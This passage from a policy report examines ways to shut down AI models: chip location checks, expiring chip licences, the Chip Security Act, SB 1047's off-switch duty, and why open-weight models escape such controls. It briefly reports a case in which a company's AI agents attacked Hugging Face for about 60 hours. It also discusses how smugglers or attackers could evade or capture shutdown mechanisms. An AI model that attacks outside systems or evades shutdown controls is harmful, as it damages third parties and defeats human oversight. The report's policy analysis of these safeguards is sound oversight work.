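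A slow reply is also ambiguous, since the chip may be in China or the network may be busy. If officials checked one million exported chips every month and one in a thousand of the chips that were where they should be failed, they would have about 1,000 false leads a month. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that enforcing a location-check law would require only ten extra staff at BIS, who would also write the regulations and process licences.

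IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal, estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Georgetown research centre, calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". It recommends combining pings with physical inspections and having a certified third party run the servers. CSET concludes that the checks would generate useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that their shortcomings have received too little attention.

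Chip-tracking technology exists at least in part. Developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026). In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, nevertheless called the proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed it.

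### Usage limits and licences that expire

A location check does not stop a chip from running. That would require a usage limit or an expiring licence, both of which are still mostly at the design stage for AI chips.

| Feature | What it would do | Use in a shutdown | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Shows that a chip is within a certain distance of a server | Helps officials find the machines | Demonstrated on H100s |
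| Usage limit | Caps a chip's speed, or how many chips can work together | Could hinder large training runs, but not small-scale use of a finished model | Mostly design |
| Expiring licence | Makes a chip slow down or stop unless it receives a new authorisation | Could stop training or use once the licence runs out | Mostly design |

With an expiring licence, the chip would check a digital signature that only the licensing authority could produce. In an emergency, the authority would refuse to renew the licence and would not need to reach the chip. The Center for a New American Security proposed chips of this kind in 2024.

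Shorter licences let an authority stop chips faster but increase the risk of accidental shutdowns. If licences last 30 days and chips renew at different times, a chip runs for an average of 15 more days after the authority decides to stop it. The agents' attack on Hugging Face was over in about 60 hours. With one-hour licences, the average delay falls to 30 minutes, but a six-hour failure of the licensing system would stop every chip that depended on it. With 30-day licences, the same failure would stop fewer than one chip in a hundred.

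Officials would also have to know which chips were running the model. A cloud operator can move a model from one machine to another within minutes, and refusing licences to a whole data centre would cut off its other customers. In practice, officials would need the operator's help, and an operator willing to help could disconnect the customer without any special chip.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks or similar measures a condition of exporting advanced chips. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in May 2025. A House committee approved its version by voice vote on March 26, 2026, with bipartisan support. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) notes that the vote came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to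 Chinese buyers.

Supporters now want to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last one needed to add three chip bills to the defence bill, and that leaders expected to release the text within days. As of December 5, Congress had not passed the defence bill.

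The final wording may change, but the most detailed recent version is the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered in June. It would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism". This could be a ping, a periodic inspection, or a statement from a reliable American company that it still has all its chips. Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal experience, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler who knew the date could return the chips before the inspection. Her concern is sound, though the Secretary could fix this by regulation.

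The Huizenga text would do little to help anyone shut down a model. It does not direct the Secretary to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic have much of their computing power. It also says it does not direct the Secretary to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

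*The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, overstates this clause by saying that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. A law that does not direct an official to do something may still allow it, and the same text lets the Secretary require "enhanced" mechanisms after a later study. If lawmakers want a ban, they could write that the Secretary may not require a kill switch.

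### Nvidia, China and suspected kill switches

Nvidia has rejected such features with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It has a commercial reason to do so, because foreign buyers may not want a chip that another government can turn off. The concern extends beyond sales, since a hospital or power company in an allied country would have the same worry, particularly after the US government's order in June cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models overnight.

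China has already reacted to the possibility. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier US export limits. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Epoch AI records that China then restricted imports of the H20, even though the United States had just lifted its own restrictions. China's suspicion may have been sincere, but the restrictions also served its aim of getting Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

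Beijing objected again in July 2026, when Congress moved to put the three chip measures into the defence bill. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that this time the complaint was about trade. The Huizenga text would address the risk of losing customers by having the Secretary assess foreign competitors every year and by allowing a waiver if the rules placed an undue burden on American companies. If buyers switched to chips without such features, the United States would lose both the sales and the means of control.

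### Cheaper training and scattered training

Controls on computing power become less effective as training becomes more efficient. In Anthropic's example of normal progress, algorithmic efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model two years later with about 1.1×10²⁵ operations. Training in 29 days would then take about 5,600 H100s instead of 50,000, and the model would fall below both of SB 1047's compute thresholds.

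The most capable models would still need the largest clusters, because developers have been using the savings for bigger training runs. Compute controls can therefore cover frontier models even as older abilities spread to smaller developers. Regulators could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but they would then have many more clusters to watch. The world's chips at the end of 2025 were enough for at most about 440 clusters of 50,000 H100s each, or about 3,900 clusters of 5,600 each.

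A developer could also split a training run among several sites. Five sites rated at 2×10¹⁹ operations per second would each be below SB 1047's cluster threshold, but together they would reach it. Keeping the sites synchronized would be difficult. Sending one trillion weights of two bytes each takes less than three minutes over a 100-gigabit connection but more than four hours over a one-gigabit connection. Developers can exchange updates less often, though this makes training less efficient. Even if it halved the sites' output, the run would only lengthen from 29 days to 58.

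The November export rule counts data centres that share work, including over digital links, as a single system, so dividing the machines among buildings does not avoid its threshold. A customer who rents from several unrelated companies is harder to catch, because each company sees only the computing power it supplies. Identity checks would help only if someone could compare the companies' records. SB 1047 allowed the Attorney General to request these records but did not require operators to send them otherwise.

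### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing power, enough for 13 clusters at SB 1047's threshold. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000 of the total, but courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations. The largest case involves $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers.

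Smuggling has continued since. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026) mapped active routes through university purchases and intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Front companies can also deceive manufacturers. CSIS cites an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used them to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC.

These figures show that some chips get past export controls, but not that the controls are useless. The smuggled chips were about 3 percent of the world's total, and Epoch notes that they can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. For a shutdown, however, even this small share matters, because no cooperative operator controls them and officials may not know where they are.

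CNAS (2025) proposed requiring companies to notify BIS when controlled chips change hands, and adding location checks in software. Both would help with future sales but would do less about chips that are already missing, since a smuggler has no reason to install an update that reports a chip's location. Smugglers would have to install it only if the chip stopped working without it, and such a mechanism would be very close to the kill switch that Nvidia rejects.

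### Running a finished model

A finished model can run on very few chips. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would fill 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips could hold the weights. In practice, an operator would probably use two standard servers with eight chips each. A cluster of 50,000 H100s has more than 3,000 times as many chips. Even the November rule's threshold of about 760 chips would be enough to run 47 copies of this model at once.

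SB 1047's cluster duties would have missed most such use, because they applied only to customers with enough computing resources to train a covered model. Lawmakers could require cloud companies to be able to disconnect any customer on request, whatever its size. This would take little extra work, since these companies already cut off customers who don't pay. The main difficulty would be finding the right account. The requirement would not help with open weights that people run on their own machines.

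Serving millions of users takes many copies of a model and many servers, so cloud operators acting together could end a popular service even against the developer's wishes. A thief running a stolen copy on two servers would be much harder to stop.

### A switch that attackers could capture

An attacker who gained control of a remote off-switch could shut down hospital software and financial services along with the AI model it was built to stop, or demand money not to. One switch for the most widely used chips would also be far more dangerous than separate switches at each developer, because a single break-in could affect every developer. The Huizenga text calls for a study of whether stronger chip controls would introduce new vulnerabilities, which covers part of this danger.

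The danger from a stolen signing key depends on the chip's design. If the chip obeys a remote "stop" command, the thief can stop it at once. If it needs a licence that expires, the thief could keep forbidden chips running, but could stop other people's chips only by blocking their renewals until the licences ran out. Longer licences give defenders more time to restore the system but also slow a legitimate shutdown.

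Dividing control of a stop command among several organisations would make it harder to steal. Suppose the command needs signatures from any three of five keyholders, and an attacker has an independent 5 percent chance of stealing each key. The chance of stealing at least three is about 0.12 percent. But if all five keyholders use the same flawed software, one successful attack could capture every key, and the risk might be close to 5 percent. If renewing a licence also took three signatures, an attacker could stop renewals by disabling three keyholders.

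Cloud operators' controls and chip-level switches are both vulnerable to hackers, but a flaw in the hardware could last as long as the chips. A break-in at one cloud operator affects that operator's customers, and its staff can replace a compromised system in days. Until engineers have tested a chip-level switch against capable attackers, lawmakers would do better to require cluster operators to maintain and practise using their existing means of disconnecting customers.

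## Open-weight models and the objections of open-source developers

Cloud operators can disconnect a customer, but they cannot shut off a model that people run on their own machines, and anyone can run an open-weight model this way. Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. Governments cannot recall the copies either. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported more than one million downloads of Meta's open model. If a government ordered all those users to delete their copies and 99.9 percent obeyed, about 1,000 copies would remain, and their owners could duplicate them.

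An open-weight model's files are easy to store. Tunguz (2026) records that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights take up 2,800 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model would take at least 35 H100 chips, which would require five standard eight-chip servers. At the rental price of $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier, those servers would cost $80 an hour.

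A shutdown duty that covered every copy would therefore be impossible to meet, and in practice would ban open release. In 2024, several of the best-known critics of SB 1047 believed California was about to impose such a duty.

### Did the bill require the impossible?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, wrote in July 2024 that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI", in a post reproduced by Fortune (2024). Andrew Ng, the founder of Google Brain, called the bill an attack on open source in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) focused on the off-switch in an opinion article for Fortune, arguing that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone might delete. She also feared that students would lose access to models they needed to study.

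In Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, the law professor Mark Lemley made the more technical argument that developers who publish their code cannot ensure that an off-switch still works, because they cannot track other people's changes to it. He was right about the technology, but the bill did not require developers to ensure this.

In May, State Senator Scott Wiener's *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) explained that the shutdown duty would end once a developer had released the weights, which made it "more friendly" to open-source developers than to closed ones. On July 1 he wrote to two of the bill's main opponents, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator. That letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), said a recent amendment had made the limit "crystal clear".

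Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on August 2 that the amendment exempted copies outside the developer's control from the shutdown duty only if they were derivatives, not if they were covered models themselves. That was an accurate reading of one clause, but the bill also counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a court would probably have exempted copies downloaded by others anyway. Wiener's final amendments later that month removed the ambiguity.

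Li's article appeared before that final change, but after Wiener and a legislative committee had addressed her concern. In its June analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". In *Dear Fei-Fei*, a public reply to Li, the psychologist and AI commentator Gary Marcus similarly noted that the duty did not cover open models outside the original developer's control.

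Andreessen Horowitz also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch, much like a backdoor in encryption. The committee's amendments had largely addressed this concern too, by letting developers build the switch into the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of into the model itself. A company that can turn off its own servers does not need to put a shutdown mechanism in the model files it publishes. Attackers could still target the company's control systems, but any hosted service carries that risk.

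The final bill therefore did not make open release impossible. A company like Meta would have needed to be able to shut down only the copies of its open model that it ran itself. The off-switch would not have affected copies that others had downloaded, which are the hardest to stop.

### Responsibility for other people's versions

Mozilla, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI, which all support open development, wrote to Wiener on August 8, 2024. Their letter, published by Mozilla (2024), did not mention the shutdown duty. They worried more that developers would be responsible for what strangers did with their models. They wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot give an assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note, and that trying to control how people use a model would threaten users' privacy.

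In a letter posted by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren predicted that if the law held developers liable for later misuse, they would naturally "stop releasing open-source models". The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, argued that companies have little or no control over a model after someone downloads it.

Wiener replied that people could already sue a developer whose carelessness had injured them, whatever the size of the model. Under his bill, only the Attorney General could sue, and only over the largest models. But the bill would have added to existing liability. It would also have voided contract terms that shifted liability under the bill to users, so a disclaimer in an open licence would not have protected the developer from the state.

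According to the committee's June analysis, the state could act on an imminent threat to public safety or on harm short of a catastrophe, so Wiener went too far when he wrote in his July letter that it could sue only after one had occurred. Andreessen Horowitz also overstated its case when it argued that existing liability was limited because contracts often rule out negligence claims for purely economic loss. That rule protects a developer much less against a stranger whose health or property a model has damaged than against a disappointed customer.

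The final text from the California Legislature kept several duties that did not depend on who controlled a copy. Before releasing a covered model, the developer had to:

- test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and explain how the tests allowed for later modifications;
- take reasonable care to add safeguards against derivatives causing such harm;
- take reasonable care, as far as possible, to make derivatives' actions traceable to them.

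It could not release the model at all if a derivative posed an unreasonable risk.

The Assembly committee had also doubted that developers could guarantee the safety of modified copies. Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for a copy unless someone fine-tuned it with at least 30 percent of the computing power needed for a model to be covered. The committee cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. OpenAI's guidance indicated that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, about one for every 65 million in the leaked figure, could start to change a model's behaviour.

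Under the later "reasonable care" standard, developers no longer had to give an assurance about every possible change to a model. But a developer who knew that users could cheaply remove a safeguard could not sensibly rely on that safeguard when deciding whether to publish the weights. If the model was dangerous enough, keeping the weights private might have been the only careful choice.

The critics were therefore partly right that the bill would discourage open release. It was meant to discourage the release of models that strangers could easily adapt to cause mass casualties, which is hard to call a flaw. But it might also have discouraged the release of safer models, because nobody can test every modification and a company that gives its weights away earns little direct revenue to offset the legal risk. The exclusions for publicly available information and for harm the model had not materially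 enabled would have reduced this effect. Mozilla still opposed the bill after the legislature passed it with these exclusions.

### Big companies, start-ups and universities

Critics also feared that the bill would concentrate power over AI in a few rich firms and hold back start-ups and open-source developers (Fortune, 2024). Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that big companies employ many lawyers, whereas even well-funded start-ups spend most of their money on computing power.

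The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that people who fine-tuned a model on a small scale would have had no obligations, so the bill's direct costs would have fallen mainly on the richest developers. Most start-ups and students would have lost out only if large developers had stopped publishing the models they used. This objection therefore rests largely on the fear that developers would be liable for derivatives of their models.

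Andreessen Horowitz tried to show that the bill would soon affect start-ups directly. It listed Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 and probably GPT-4 as models that had already passed the threshold of 3×10²⁵ operations. But that threshold applied to the computing power used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered, and the firm had counted the computing power used to train these models originally. The firm was right that the text at the time set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Wiener added a $10 million minimum later that month.

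Li raised a better point about universities. Their models were too small for the bill to cover, but might have passed the threshold if governments had invested more in public research. A university that spent over $100 million on training a model would have had the same duties as OpenAI. That seems fair, since its model could be just as dangerous, although the university might have needed public money for the audits too.

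Because Newsom vetoed the bill, nobody can know how many developers would have stopped publishing. Fortune (2024) reported that he then named Li to lead the group of experts that would advise on future legislation.

Another objection has become more important since then. A letter to the speaker of the Assembly, which the House Science Committee Democrats also published, argued that a restriction in California would not stop someone from releasing a derivative in another state, and that Californians could still download it. Wiener's usual answer was that the bill applied to any company doing business in California. That would have worked against Meta, but it would have had little effect on a Chinese company that published weights without doing business in the state.

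### How later laws treat open models

The EU's AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, including technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model that poses systemic risk loses the exemption, and its developer must then test it, reduce its risks and report incidents, just as OpenAI and Anthropic must. This division is sensible because outsiders can learn a lot about a model from its published weights, but publishing them does not make the model less dangerous.

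Mozilla and its co-authors had warned that such exemptions depend on how the law defines "open". SB 1047's definition at the time required that anyone be able to freely modify and redistribute the model, but many developers attach legal or technical limits to prevent misuse. The AI Act raises a similar problem because its exemption requires a licence that allows people to use, modify and distribute the model. A developer that banned dangerous uses in its licence might lose the exemption.

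The Act also lets the European Commission order a developer to withdraw or "recall" a model. The developer of an open-weight model could take down its own download page and stop offering the model in Europe, but it could not recover copies that people had already downloaded.

The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. The U.S. House of Representatives draft covers companies that run a model and offer it through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". A company that only publishes weights is probably not covered, since someone who downloads a model does not need the publisher's machines to run it. A cloud company that ran an open model for paying customers could be covered if it met the bill's cost and revenue tests, but its switch would stop only its own service.

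| Law | Must the developer be able to stop published copies? | Main duties for an open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No, only copies it controls | For covered models: testing, reasonable care over derivatives, and no release if the risk is unreasonable |
| EU AI Act (in force) | No | Fewer documents below the systemic-risk level; full duties above it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | No, only commercial hosted services | Probably none for publishing weights |

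When updating which companies the American bill covers, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider how companies make model weights available, but the draft does not specify whether open release should count for or against including a company. If the Secretary required a shutdown switch for every published copy, no developer could comply, so the rule would effectively ban open release. Congress should make a decision of that size.

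### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at about three months in October 2025. Epoch also reported that the best open models were an average of four months behind on its overall index from January to May 2026. They were further behind in hacking. Epoch put that gap at six to seven months in October, while the UK institute estimated four to seven months in August, according to Semafor.

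The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to summarizing the gap in a single number because that hides which abilities open models have and which they lack.

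Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared scores in June. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. By then, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60. All these estimates predate the closed models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November, which may have widened the gap. A lag of about half a year is a reasonable estimate for hacking, but the lag for other dangerous abilities is less certain.

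Most of the leading open models come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes the GLM models and joined the Seoul commitments in 2024. American open models include Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights that Thinking Machines released in July 2026. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall sees the popularity of the Chinese models as a sign that developers' own safeguards can guarantee little.

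### What a law for hosted models can still do

Open models do not weaken the case for an off-switch when a hosted model is causing the harm. If a company's agents are attacking outside systems, shutting them down ends that attack, even if people can download other models. Officials could not shut down an agent running on published weights unless they found the machines it was running on.

A shutdown is much less effective at keeping an ability from the public. If open models are six months behind, withdrawing a closed model on its release day delays wide access to its abilities by about six months. Withdrawing it three months later delays access by only about three. A shutdown order that stays in force after open models catch up mostly affects people who obey the law or prefer a hosted service.

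Those months are useful only if people use them to prepare. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. This was a research test of what the model can do, not evidence of an actual attack. Because GLM-5.3 is an open model, no shutdown order could remove this ability. Mozilla could reduce the danger by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

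A law that binds only hosted models gives customers another reason to switch to open ones. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that open models are already cheaper and easier to customise, and that businesses can run them in-house. Businesses that need the strongest models will probably keep using closed ones, but if many others switched, a government could shut down less of the AI in use. This is a reason to keep shutdown powers narrow and predictable.

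Governments could try to restrict the open models instead. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the US government had not imposed a general ban or added the Chinese developers to its trade blacklist over claims that they had copied American models. It was relying on narrower measures such as bans on government purchases. TechRepublic reports that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to ban these models because of the likely effect on costs and competition. A ban could remove Chinese models from American companies' products, but it would do little against criminals, who would ignore it.

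China has more influence over future releases. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for more open-source development and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance these aims. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that some analysts think the government may tighten the rules as the models become more capable. If China stopped further open releases, the gap would probably widen and foreign shutdown laws would become more effective, although people would keep the models they had already downloaded.

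### Benefits of openness

Mozilla and its co-authors argue that openness lets researchers, campaigners and regulators test a model more easily. This is one of the strongest arguments for open release. Anyone with enough computing power can test GLM-5.3 without asking Z.ai, whereas METR needed OpenAI's invitation to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI chose the questions.

Open scrutiny helps honest users and helps developers improve the next model, but it cannot make a model that has already been released safe. When someone discovers a bug in open-source software, users install the repaired version because the bug puts them at risk. A person who wants to misuse a model benefits from its weakness and will keep the version that has it.

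Open weights also help researchers and students who cannot afford to train a frontier model. Li is right that they need models they can inspect and modify. A hosted service is a poor substitute because the company can change or withdraw the model during an experiment. But most of this work does not require the most dangerous model as soon as it is ready. An older model, or supervised access to a new one, would often be enough.

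Open weights also protect users from losing access when a developer or government shuts a model down. The June 2026 order cut off Anthropic's foreign customers overnight, but it could not have stopped them from running a model already stored on their own servers. An open model could therefore be a valuable backup for a British hospital, even if it were less capable. Criminal groups get the same protection, and no licence or law can limit it to legitimate users.

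The evidence of misuse supports caution more than a general ban. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and the Assembly committee warned that people could use open tools for deepfake pornography and targeted propaganda. The Firefox test suggests that serious hacking ability is now widely available. None of this proves that open models have caused a catastrophe. Criminals can misuse hosted models too, but the developer of a hosted model has a chance to notice and block them.

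### Controls before and after publication

Nobody can take back published weights, so developers need better evidence of safety before publishing them than before launching a hosted service. Testers should assume that users will remove the safeguards. To simulate this, testers can fine-tune the model themselves, try to restore abilities that the safeguards normally block, and give it the tools an attacker would have. SB 1047's requirement that testing account for later modifications was sound, even though no test could cover them all.

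The tests should also measure how much danger the new model would add beyond what existing tools already make possible. Wiener described his bill as focused on this "marginal risk". Publishing a model that is no more capable than existing open ones adds little danger. But if each developer compares its model only with the latest release, a long series of small improvements could make a very dangerous ability public even though no single release added much risk. Also comparing each model with those from a year or two earlier would make the trend easier to see.

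A staged release would let the developer gather more evidence before publishing the weights, which is irreversible. The developer could first give access to selected testers, then offer a hosted version to the public, and publish the weights only after some months without serious problems. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the tests missed an ability that would cause $10 billion in damage if the weights became public. If three months of hosted use had a 70 percent chance of revealing that ability before it did serious damage, waiting would avert an expected loss of $140 million (0.02 × 0.7 × $10 billion). The wait would be worthwhile if it cost less than that. If a similar open model were already available and nine-tenths of the damage would happen anyway, the benefit would fall to $14 million.

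Staged release applies only to developers who agree to it or whose government requires it. If all of them waited three months before publishing, a four-month lag would grow to seven, but a single developer that published immediately could undo much of that gain.

After publication, sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model or limit who may download it. People will still share copies elsewhere, so this works best in the first hours and against users without much technical skill. Sites can also remove modified versions that lack the original safeguards. This helps because many would-be misusers cannot strip out the safeguards themselves and need a ready-made version. Cloud companies can disconnect customers who use an open model for attacks, which helps with the largest models because they need so many chips that many users will rent computing power.

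The remaining protection has to come from outside the model. For biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, the House Science Committee Democrats recommended controlling the physical tools needed to build them. Such controls apply whether someone gets instructions from a hosted model, an open one or a textbook. Cyberattacks don't depend on tools that can be controlled this way, so software makers have to fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. Developers of closed models could help by giving software makers early access to models with new hacking abilities, months before an open model is likely to match those abilities.
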